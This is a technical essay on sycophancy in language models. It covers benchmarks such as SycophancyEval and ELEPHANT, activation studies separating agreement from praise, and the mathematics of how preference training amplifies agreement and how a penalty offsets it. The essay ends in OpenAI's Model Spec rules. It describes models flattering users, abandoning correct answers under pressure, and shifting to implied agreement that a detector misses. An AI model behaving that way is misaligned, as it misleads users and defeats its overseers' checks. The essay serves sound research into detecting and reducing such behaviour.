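# Rules and principles against sycophancy as part of a language model's training reward

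## Sycophancy and the rule component of a reward

Sycophancy in a language model is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. It includes undue agreement, where a model endorses a claim the evidence does not support because the user believes it. It also includes flattery, which is undeserved praise for the user or their question or work.

Developers train chat assistants partly on people's judgments of which of two replies is better. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people sometimes prefer the sycophantic reply. Some developers therefore also have a grading model score each reply against a written rule prohibiting flattery or undue agreement, and include that score in the reward. The word "sycophancy" covers several behaviours, so what such a rule can achieve depends first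 on which behaviour it names.

### Kinds of sycophancy

Suppose a user writes that the Danube flows into the Adriatic and asks for towns near its mouth. An assistant that lists Adriatic ports has agreed with a false claim, since the river ends in the Black Sea. An assistant can also abandon a correct answer when challenged. For example, a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell, the assistant answers 1989, and the user replies "Are you sure?" The assistant then apologises and offers 1990, although the user has given no evidence.

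Inflated feedback concerns the user's own work. For example, a user shares a short story, says they wrote it, and the assistant tells them the plot is consistent even though the ending contradicts the opening. Unearned praise can occur when there is no piece of work and no mistake, as when a user asks how many grams are in a kilogram and the assistant exclaims "What a brilliant question!" before answering correctly.

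The Danube and Berlin Wall replies are examples of undue agreement. The only fault in the kilogram reply is flattery. The story feedback contains both, since the assistant praises the author and endorses the author's presumed opinion of the plot.

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the sycophantic behaviours they covered by whether a reply addresses the user's position or the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Forty-four papers covered replies that openly give in to the user on checkable claims. Twelve covered open praise of the user's abilities or work, and only one covered implied deference to the user.

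They also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deference conveyed through tone averaged 0.21, close to neutral. The averages were reliable, but one researcher's ratings predicted another's poorly. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.18 for individual raters. If a rule merely forbids "sycophancy", its grader has to decide which behaviours count, and experts disagree about that. Even OpenAI's description of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, "overly flattering or agreeable", covers two behaviours.

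### Tests that elicit it

Sharma and colleagues built SycophancyEval, a set of prompts that keep the task the same but vary what the user reveals about their own view. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, extended the idea to personal advice, where there is no answer key. They treat sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that a person wants others to uphold.

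| Test | Category | What the prompt contains | What counts as sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycophancyEval | Feedback | A solution, argument or poem that the user claims to like, dislike, have written or not have written | Comments that grow warmer or harsher with the user's remark |
| SycophancyEval | Are you sure? | A challenge to the model's answer, without evidence | Apologising for a correct answer, or abandoning it |
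| SycophancyEval | Answer | A question plus the user's hesitant guess | Answers that follow the guess at the cost of accuracy |
| SycophancyEval | Mimicry | A famous poem under the wrong poet's name | An analysis that repeats the wrong name without correcting it |
| ELEPHANT | Validation | A request for advice | Affirming the user's feelings or perspective |
| ELEPHANT | Indirectness | A request for advice | Hedging or vague suggestion in place of clear guidance |
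| ELEPHANT | Framing | A request or statement that rests on a doubtful assumption | Accepting the assumption |
| ELEPHANT | Moral | One quarrel, told from each side in turn | Telling both sides that they are not at fault |

The SycophancyEval results cover five assistants from 2023 and are out of date, but they show how large the effects of sycophancy could be. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged, and Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user offered a wrong guess.

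Some validation is ordinary courtesy, so for advice questions in ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues subtract the human rate of each behavior from the model's rate. The 11 models tested validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people, avoided direct guidance in 84% compared with 21%, and accepted the user's framing in 88% compared with 60%. For the moral category, the researchers took posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where strangers judge who is at fault in a quarrel, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side. The models told both parties they were not at fault in 48% of pairs. If the retellings keep the facts intact, an unusual but consistent moral view cannot explain this result, which makes the moral measure the most convincing of the four.

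ELEPHANT's validation score would make a poor training target. *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark, reports that the scorer flags any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply, but passes deliberately cold replies. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports that judges sometimes counted sympathy for a third person in the story as validation of the user. Training directly against this score would probably make replies colder without making them more honest.

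Tests of sycophancy can also rank the same model very differently. SycEval, which measures whether models drop correct answers after a rebuttal, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers, while ELEPHANT ranks it as the least sycophantic. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the tests measuring different behaviours.

### Agreement and praise inside the model

Such reversals would be unsurprising if the behaviours had separate causes within a model. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) examined sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. They wrote arithmetic and simple factual items, and independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply contained lavish praise. For the question 18 − 12, agreeing with a user who claims 5 is sycophantic agreement, and agreeing with one who claims 6 is genuine agreement. They kept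 only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that they would not mistake ignorance for deference.

Next they recorded the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. For each behaviour, they took the average activations over replies that showed it and subtracted the average over replies that did not, which gave a direction associated with that behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, the directions for sycophantic agreement (echoing a false claim) and genuine agreement (echoing a true one) nearly coincided in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and partly recovered in later layers, so the two kinds of agreement can differ inside the network even when the replies look alike. The praise direction's similarity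 to both stayed below 0.2 throughout.

Two different directions could still affect the same behaviours. To check, Vennemeyer and colleagues added each direction to the activations while the model was generating text, and measured how its behaviour changed. In Qwen3-30B, adding the sycophantic agreement direction shifted that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and the next most affected behaviour by 1.0. The effects were less separate in Llama-3.1-8B, where adding the praise direction shifted praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

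Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that reducing one form of sycophancy need not reduce another, so a model could stop endorsing false claims and still flatter users. Extending this to a training rule is an inference, because they steered activations and trained no model on a rule. The unsteered model also hardly ever agreed sycophantically on the controlled items, so those experiments induced the behaviour rather than removing it. They also concede that cruder "sycophancy" directions shift several behaviours at once, and a training update might do the same.

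The divisions also vary between models. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared the directions for giving way on facts and giving way on opinions. The two directions were close in Gemma-3-12B (cosine 0.84) and slightly opposed in Llama-3.1-8B (−0.11). A developer has to measure whether a rule against false agreement also curbs flattery in each model.

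### From paired comparisons to a reward

A language model can be treated as a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability it assigns to each possible reply $y$ to a prompt $x$. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) formally describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes that policy.

People see two replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, a network that gives each reply a number $r(x,y)$, so that differences between the numbers predict the choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

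$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two replies have equal rewards, the formula predicts that each will be chosen half the time. If one reply's reward is higher by 1, the formula predicts that it will be chosen 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 raises this to 88%. Fitting adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so this preference reward has no natural zero. A reply can gain the same lead by being right or by agreeing with the annotator, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

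Training then makes high-reward replies more probable. An unchecked policy can drift towards odd text that happens to score well, so the objective subtracts a penalty for distance from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ over the new policy's own replies. It is zero when the policies match and grows as the new policy favours replies that were improbable under the old one. A large $\beta$ makes the penalty cheap and the pressure towards reward strong. (Many papers use $\beta$ for the penalty's own coefficient, the inverse of this one.)

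The ideal solution multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the starting policy agrees with a false claim in 20% of replies and corrects it in 80%, and the reward scores agreement one unit higher than correction, the trained policy agrees in 40% of replies when $\beta = 1$ and 65% when $\beta = 2$. A starting policy that never agreed would still never agree after training, whatever the value of $\beta$.

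Best-of-N sampling applies a reward without retraining the model. The developer samples N replies from the unchanged policy, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring one. If 20% of the policy's replies agreed with the user and these always outscored the corrections, best-of-4 would return agreement 59% of the time and best-of-16 would return it 97% of the time. Sharma and colleagues used this method, alongside reinforcement learning, to study which replies the preference model behind Claude 2 scored highly.

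Most sycophancy may begin before preference training, however. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on successive checkpoints of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. All three models learned from preferences by direct methods that need no separate reward model, so the result does not settle what happens when a large developer optimises hard against a learned reward. It does suggest that a rule component may have to undo sycophancy the model has already learned, as well as offset a bias in the preference reward.

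### The rule component

A rule component is the part of the reward that scores a reply against a written criterion, for example "The reply does not endorse a claim by the user that the evidence contradicts." A grader, usually another language model, reads the prompt, the reply and the criterion. It returns a score $s(x,y)$, say 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. A weight $w$ fixes how much the score counts. In the simplest arrangement the two parts add up to a composite reward:

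$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) + w\,s(x,y)$$

Training maximises $R$ instead of $r$, with the same KL penalty. A developer with several criteria can put them in a rubric and give each its own weight.

The weight $w$ must be large enough to overcome differences in the preference reward $r$. Suppose $r$ scores a flattering reply 1.5 higher than a frank one, and only the frank one meets the criterion. The flattering reply still leads by 0.5 when $w = 1$, but the frank reply leads by 0.5 when $w = 2$. A weight of 2 may be too small on another prompt where people like the flattery more.

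A well-chosen weight helps little if the grader misjudges replies, and flattery is hard to judge because the praise a person deserves depends on what they did and what they could be expected to do. "Great work" suits a five-year-old's correct sum but sounds odd when an engineer does the same sum. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) score the praise in a reply, estimate how much the user's contribution and expected ability warrant, and count only the excess. Tested against human labels, this measure had an AUROC (the chance of ranking a randomly chosen excessive reply above a randomly chosen fair one) of 0.919, compared with 0.700 for GPT-5.4 acting as a general judge. Part of the gap may arise because they tuned the measure on other labels from the same collection. Even so, a grader probably needs a standard for how much praise is deserved, which an instruction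 to spot sycophancy does not supply by itself. By this measure, 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies and 15.1% of GPT-5.4's contained excess praise, rising to 41.9% and 53.9% on moral reasoning.

The criterion itself can fail in opposite directions:

| | The user's claim is true | The user's claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The reply agrees** | Warranted agreement | Undue agreement |
| **The reply disagrees** | Reflexive disagreement | Warranted correction |

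The rule is meant to reduce undue agreement, but it can also teach a model to disagree reflexively, objecting to users whether or not they are wrong. If the criterion had been "The reply does not agree with the user", a model could earn full marks by contradicting everyone, including users who are right.

Pushback requires a similar distinction, because a model should yield to evidence but not to insistence alone. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a reward. In the paper, an explanation of how a drug moves through the body is evidence, while "As a doctor, you should agree with me" is pressure. The reward is a weighted sum of five terms, scored mostly by a model that estimates whether one text entails or contradicts another. The terms are therefore not written rules, but they combine in the same way.

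One term rewards a reply for staying close to the answer the model gave to the same evidence without pressure from the user. That reference answer changes with the evidence, so the term doesn't reward stubbornness. Another term subtracts more points the more the reply supports the user's stated opinion. It also penalises replies that agree because the evidence favours the user, so the other terms have to outweigh it in those cases. The weights on the terms therefore affect whether the model is more likely to give in to a user who is wrong or to disagree with one who is right.

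Rules against flattery carry a matching risk. The excess-praise measure does not penalize replies that praise the user less than they deserve, so a model could satisfy a grader that uses only this measure by never praising anything.

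## Theory: why preference rewards favour agreement and how large a penalty should be

A rule against undue agreement needs enough weight to offset any advantage the preference reward gives to agreeing replies. Shapira and colleagues trace that advantage to annotators' choices, then derive the smallest penalty that stops preference training from making a model more sycophantic. They consider the simplest case, where the user's message conveys a false belief and each reply either endorses or corrects it.

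### When training raises agreement

Let $A(x,y)$ equal 1 if reply $y$ endorses the belief conveyed by prompt $x$, and 0 otherwise. $A$ also equals 1 when the reply endorses a true belief, so Shapira and colleagues define a policy's sycophancy as its average value of $A$ over prompts that convey a false belief.

Because ideal training reweights each reply by $e^{\beta r}$, agreement on a given prompt changes by

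$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(A,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]$$

The covariance is positive when agreeing replies tend to have above-average values of $e^{\beta r}$. So training raises agreement if the starting policy's high-scoring replies agree with the user more often than its other replies do.

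Because $A$ is either 0 or 1, the covariance has a simpler form. Let $p$ be the share of the starting policy's replies that agree, $m_1$ the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over those replies, and $m_0$ its average over the correcting replies. Then

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Suppose $\beta = 2$, the starting policy agrees with false claims 30% of the time, and every agreeing reply has a reward of 1.0 and every correcting reply 0.6. Then $m_1 = e^{2} \approx 7.39$, $m_0 = e^{1.2} \approx 3.32$ and $Z \approx 4.54$. Training raises the agreement rate by $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 4.07 / 4.54 \approx 0.19$, from 30% to about 49%.

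The factor $p(1-p)$ keeps the change small when the starting policy almost always corrects the user. With the same rewards, a policy that began by agreeing with 1% of false claims would end up agreeing with about 2%. The risk is greatest on claims where the starting policy is already split between agreeing and correcting.

When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is roughly $1 + \beta r$, and whether agreement rises or falls depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing replies minus that of correcting replies. In the example, the gap is 0.4. Under stronger optimisation, the highest rewards dominate the averages $m_1$ and $m_0$, and Shapira and colleagues show that the direction can then reverse. Suppose every correcting reply scores 1, while 90% of agreeing replies score 0 and 10% score 3. The mean gap is −0.7, which favours correction. Starting from 30%, agreement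 falls to 26% at $\beta = 0.5$ but rises to 71% at $\beta = 2$, because the few agreeing replies that score 3 then dominate $m_1$.

Best-of-N sampling behaves similarly. Let $U$ be the share of the starting policy's replies that score no higher than $y$. Selecting the best of $N$ replies changes average agreement by exactly $N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(A, U^{N-1})$. With $N = 16$, $U^{15}$ is about 0.00003 for a reply at the median and 0.46 for one at the 95th percentile, so the change depends almost entirely on whether the top-scoring replies agree with the user. Unlike the result for training, this result does not assume that an optimiser reaches its ideal solution.

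### From annotators' choices to the reward gap

Optimisation amplifies a reward gap but does not create it. In preference training, the gap comes from comparisons in which an annotator sees an agreeing reply $y_1$ beside a correcting reply $y_0$. Shapira and colleagues summarise annotators' choices on these mixed pairs by the average log-odds that the agreeing reply wins:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}\right]$$

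If the Bradley–Terry model describes annotators exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, $B(x)$ equals the mean reward gap. Suppose annotators pick the agreeing reply 60% of the time for every mixed pair. The log-odds are then $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$, the gap in the worked example. A 60–40 preference would therefore be enough to raise agreement from 30% to 49% at $\beta = 2$.

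The gap $B(x)$ can be negative even when annotators prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% endorse something so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Annotators choose the agreeing reply in 54% of mixed pairs, but $B(x)$ is about −0.09 because the log-odds of the rare heavy losses outweigh those of the many narrow wins. Counting how often agreement wins can therefore mislead a developer about what the reward model will learn.

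Real choices also may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct preferences for which $B(x)$ is about 0.32 but the fitted reward slightly favours correction. They also show that if the true and fitted probabilities on mixed pairs all lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and differ by $\varepsilon$ on average, the mean reward gap is at least $B(x) - \varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and an average error of two percentage points, a $B(x)$ above 0.22, which corresponds to a uniform 56–44 preference, guarantees a gap in favour of agreement.

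The bias captured by $B(x)$ favours the user's view, whichever side of a debate that is. $B(x)$ can be positive both for a prompt that asserts a claim and for one that denies it, so balancing a dataset between opposing views would not remove the bias.

Annotators might favour agreement because an agreeing reply seems more supportive, even if they do not share the user's belief. This would fit the preferences Sharma and colleagues found. Annotators might also share the user's misconception and take the agreeing reply to be correct.

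A shared misconception is most likely when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such "author-coupled" labelling produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than labelling by other people. They have not tested this, but one could collect labels on the same replies from the people who wrote the prompts and from other people, then compare $B(x)$. The conjecture matters for chat products that learn from thumbs-up ratings, since the person rating a reply usually wrote the prompt. Hiring independent annotators would help less with popular misconceptions, which the annotators often share.

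### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often such gaps occur on factual questions from SycophancyEval. In each prompt, the user either hesitantly suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model with "Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 64 replies under a system instruction to support the user's stance and 64 under an instruction to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 replies.

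Agreeing replies had a higher mean reward than corrective ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly larger for the "Are you sure?" challenges and similar across the three reward models. The rewards therefore favoured correction on most prompts, where weak optimisation should make a model less sycophantic.

The 30–40% figure is a rough estimate of bias towards agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect style, because replies written under an instruction to support the user may sound warmer or more assertive, and the comparison did not control for length or sentiment. The theory also concerns agreeing replies that the starting policy writes without such an instruction, and these may differ from the ones it writes when instructed. Not every prompt contains a clear misconception; for example, one asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests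 blue.

Newer reward models have the same problem to varying degrees. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public leaderboard. It kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion from the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in about 24% to 63% of cases. The four high-ranked models ranged from 24% to 58%, so a high leaderboard position did not ensure resistance to a user's mistake. These percentages count individual answer choices and are not directly comparable with the share of prompts in the earlier experiment.

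Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the sign of the gap predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy. They divided the prompts by whether the mean gap favoured agreement or correction, then applied best-of-$N$ sampling to a model other than the one that wrote the scored replies. As $N$ grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction.

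Some of this success was to be expected, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the replies. The test still shows that a gap measured on one model's instructed replies carries over to another model's ordinary replies, and that the mean predicted the right direction even though best-of-N depends on the highest scores. They also found that the second model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than at its starting checkpoint. This is weaker evidence for the mechanism, because it compares only one pair of checkpoints and does not vary the strength of optimisation.

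### The smallest sufficient penalty

Suppose a developer wants to keep what preference training teaches while preventing it from increasing agreement with false claims. Many policies would satisfy that condition. Shapira and colleagues choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. They prove that it is unique, and that a developer can obtain it by running the same training with a corrected reward:

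$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y) & \text{if the user's belief is false} \\ r(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is a composite reward whose rule component scores −1 for endorsing a false belief and 0 for anything else, with weight $\lambda$.

The right $\lambda$ follows from a short calculation. Subtracting $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing reply multiplies the average $m_1$ by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$ and leaves $m_0$ alone. The trained policy then agrees with probability

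$$\frac{p\,e^{-\beta\lambda} m_1}{p\,e^{-\beta\lambda} m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

This equals the starting rate $p$ exactly when $e^{-\beta\lambda} m_1 = m_0$. Solving for $\lambda$, and applying no penalty when training would not have raised agreement anyway, gives

$$\lambda^{*} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the worked example, $m_1/m_0 = e^{0.8}$, so a penalty of $\lambda^{*} = 0.4$ brings agreement back from 49% to 30%. This penalty equals the mean reward gap because all replies of one kind have the same reward. In the earlier case, where one in ten agreeing replies scored 3, the mean gap was −0.7, so a developer who set the penalty from average rewards would conclude that none was needed. However, $\lambda^{*}$ at $\beta = 2$ is 0.86.

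The correction to the reward is minimal because it deducts the same amount from every agreeing reply, so it changes only the balance between agreeing and correcting. If ordinary training makes a clear correction three times as probable as a rambling one, training with the corrected reward does too.

The formula for $\lambda^{*}$ does not contain $p$, and the penalty preserves whatever rate of agreement a model had before preference training. A policy that starts out endorsing 30% of false claims still endorses 30% of them afterwards. This makes the penalty less useful for models like the three that Yang and colleagues studied, which acquired most of their sycophancy before preference training.

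Reducing agreement below the starting rate takes a larger penalty. Setting the trained probability equal to a target $t$ instead of $p$ gives

$$\lambda_t = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{m_1}{m_0} + \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}\right]$$

In the worked example, $\lambda = 1.0$ lowers agreement with false claims from 49% to about 11%, and reaching 5% requires $\lambda \approx 1.45$. If the user's belief is false, accuracy gives no reason to stop at the starting rate. A smaller penalty, however, stays closer to ordinary training and does less damage when the grader is wrong.

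Computing a separate $\lambda^{*}$ for each prompt would require a lot of computation, and the values might not generalise to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all false-belief prompts, which keeps the average rate from rising but could still let it rise on individual prompts. Papadatos and Freedman had found in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) that a penalty of this general form reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

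Average agreement can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose half the prompts have a reward gap of 0.8 and half have none, agreement starts at 30% on every prompt, and $\beta = 2$. A penalty of about 0.47 on every prompt keeps average agreement at 30%, but agreement rises to 45% on the prompts with a gap and falls to 14% on the others. If the first half were about medicine and the second half about geography, the model would have become more sycophantic about medicine while meeting the overall constraint.

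A penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the reward it modifies. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reward models can rank every pair of replies identically and still train different policies, because training depends on the size of the differences in reward. If a new reward model doubled every difference, a developer would have to double $\lambda$ to offset the same preference for agreement.

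### When the grader cannot tell true claims from false ones

The corrected reward applies the penalty only when the user's belief is false. Suppose instead that the grader detects agreement but cannot judge the claim, so it penalises all agreement alike. Let the starting policy agree with true claims 80% of the time, and let the preference reward again score agreement at 1.0 and disagreement at 0.6. At $\beta = 2$ the results are:

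| | Agreement with false claims | Agreement with true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 30% | 80% |
| Trained without a penalty | 49% | 90% |
| Trained with λ = 0.4 on all agreement | 30% | 80% |
| Trained with λ = 1.0 on all agreement | 11% | 55% |

With $\lambda = 1.0$ the model endorses only 11% of false claims, but it has learned to disagree reflexively and now disputes 45% of true ones, compared with 10% after training without a penalty. A grader that exempted true claims from the penalty would have achieved the same 11% while leaving agreement with true claims at 90%. The untargeted penalty does more harm under stronger optimisation. At $\beta = 5$, the same $\lambda = 1.0$ would leave the model agreeing with only 17% of true claims.

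Whether an untargeted penalty helps overall depends on how often users are right. A response is correct if it agrees with a true claim or corrects a false one. If half of users' claims are true, the share of correct responses rises from 71% without a penalty to 75% at $\lambda = 0.4$, then falls to 72% at $\lambda = 1.0$. If 80% of their claims are true, every positive untargeted penalty lowers the share, which falls from 82% to 78% and then to 61% at the same penalties. A targeted penalty of 1.0 would instead raise it to 90%. In all of these cases, the largest penalty would score best on a test made up entirely of false claims.

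In their theory of reward corrections, Lamparth and colleagues make a related distinction between two ways a correction can reduce the quality of replies. It can be too large, which a developer can fix by scaling it down. It can also target a feature that carries real information about quality, in which case scaling it down generally does not solve the problem. Agreement is such a feature whenever users are often right. In the example, reducing the untargeted penalty from 1.0 to 0.4 restores much of the agreement with true claims, but it also restores agreement with false claims.

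Fein and colleagues ran into this difficulty in actual reward models when they tried to remove sycophancy by deleting a single direction associated with user agreement from a model's activations. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. The same method worked well for simpler biases, such as a preference for long replies. The failure of one linear method does not rule out better ones, but it suggests that reward models do not store undue agreement as a separate quantity that a developer can subtract.

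A grader can sometimes detect undue agreement without an answer key. In *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026), the grader compares a reply with fresh replies to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the model reaches the same judgement without the opinion, its agreement is probably sincere. A model that shares the user's misconception would pass this test, because the opinion has not changed its answer. Its error would be a failure of knowledge, which Shapira and colleagues also distinguish from sycophancy.

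### Optimising against an imperfect detector

Shapira and colleagues describe the penalty as a theoretical correction and did not test it. Their experiments measured reward gaps and the effect of those gaps on best-of-N selection. They expect that penalising agreement would reduce it if a developer had a reliable detector, but they think it is harder to know whether sycophancy can be reduced without losing the other benefits of preference training. Their proof shows that the corrected policy is as close as possible to the ordinary one in KL divergence, but this does not settle the question because KL divergence does not measure how helpful the replies are.

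The detector could be a language model judge, a small trained classifier, or a probe on the model's activations. Shapira and colleagues worry that none would remain reliable once training optimises against it. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a reply can endorse it through selective framing that is hard to tell from neutrality. Training would then favour the kinds of agreement that the detector misses.

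Suppose the starting policy's 30% agreement with false claims in the worked example consists of 25% open agreement and 5% implied agreement, and the detector catches only the open kind. Training without a penalty produces 41% open and 8% implied agreement. With $\lambda = 1.0$, open agreement falls to 8% but implied agreement rises to 13%, so the measured rate would be 8% when the true rate is 21%. No increase in $\lambda$ could bring total agreement below about 14%. This calculation only reweights replies the model could already write, and a model in training might also learn new ways to agree that the detector misses.

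Random grading errors cause a milder problem. Gaebler and colleagues, who trained models with a sycophancy penalty, note that even a large penalty can favour the more sycophantic of two replies if the grader happens to give it the lower sycophancy score. They suggest averaging several gradings of each reply, which would reduce random error but would not help if the grader consistently misses implied agreement.

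Even with an accurate detector, a penalty could change behaviour it does not target. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, with and without a penalty on length. At the highest penalty setting, average replies shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels. The experiment did not penalise agreement, so the side effects of doing that remain uncertain. A penalty on endorsement might also encourage longer replies, because when eight models replied to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault, the replies endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter on average than the others.

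Checking the corrected reward on a fixed collection of replies would not reveal such effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a collection can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts pressure elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every reply. In their proof, changing only the starting policy is enough to produce each of these outcomes with the same collection and rewards. They recommend optimising at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward, by best-of-N sampling or a short training run, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting replies. For an agreement penalty, a developer would also need to measure agreement with true claims, because a drop in it is the direct sign of reflexive disagreement.

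## Specifications: what the published rules against flattery say

A developer who wants to penalise sycophancy has to decide what the grader should look for. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and both include rules against sycophancy. These documents are good evidence of what the developers want, but much weaker evidence of how they grade sycophancy.

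### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and behave by default. *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the first version in May 2024. That version's list of default behaviours covered objectivity and uncertainty but had no entry on sycophancy. By February 2025 OpenAI had greatly expanded the document, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that the company wanted ChatGPT to be less sycophantic.

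The "Don't be sycophantic" section of the 27 October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sets different rules for objective and subjective questions. On objective questions, the facts in a reply should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The model may acknowledge or empathise with the user's opinion, but should not change its stance "solely to agree with the user". On subjective questions, it should explain its assumptions and reasoning. When users ask for a critique, it should give constructive feedback and act as a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

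The rule for objective questions also prohibits reflexive disagreement. Suppose a model says that the Danube ends in the Black Sea when a user asks neutrally, but disputes this when the user says it first. The facts the model states have changed with the user's phrasing, which breaks the rule just as agreeing with a false claim would. The rule for critiques gives less protection because it calls for constructive feedback but does not specify how much praise good work deserves.

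The section's worked examples help fill that gap. In one, a user shares a short definition of the US electoral college and says the definition seems "kind of bad". The compliant reply calls it accurate and short, lists what a fuller one could include, and asks what the user thinks is missing. OpenAI marks two other replies as violations. One calls the definition great and would change nothing, while the other agrees it is lacking but offers only vague complaints.

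In another example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. The poem does not follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The compliant reply praises the poem at length, suggests adding a sensory detail, and mentions the departure from the pattern, noting that modern haiku need not follow it. The violating reply is also warm and specific but never mentions the pattern. The compliant reply contains more praise than the violating one, so OpenAI evidently does not ask its models to be cold.

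A neighbouring section on lying rules out white lies. In its example, a user who cheated on their girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them, and OpenAI marks the reply "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" as a violation. The compliant reply expresses sympathy, declines to predict what she will do, and offers to discuss how people rebuild trust. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the model should follow norms of politeness but not tell white lies that could amount to sycophancy and work against the user's interest.

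OpenAI also gives each provision an authority level, which determines who can override it. In the February 2025 version, context alone can override a "guideline", but only an explicit instruction can override a "user-level" default (OpenAI, 2025). The rule against sycophancy is a user-level default, so a novelist who obviously hopes for praise should still get frank feedback, while one who explicitly asks only for encouragement can presumably have it. A grader needs the whole conversation, including any instructions from the app's developer, to tell these cases apart.

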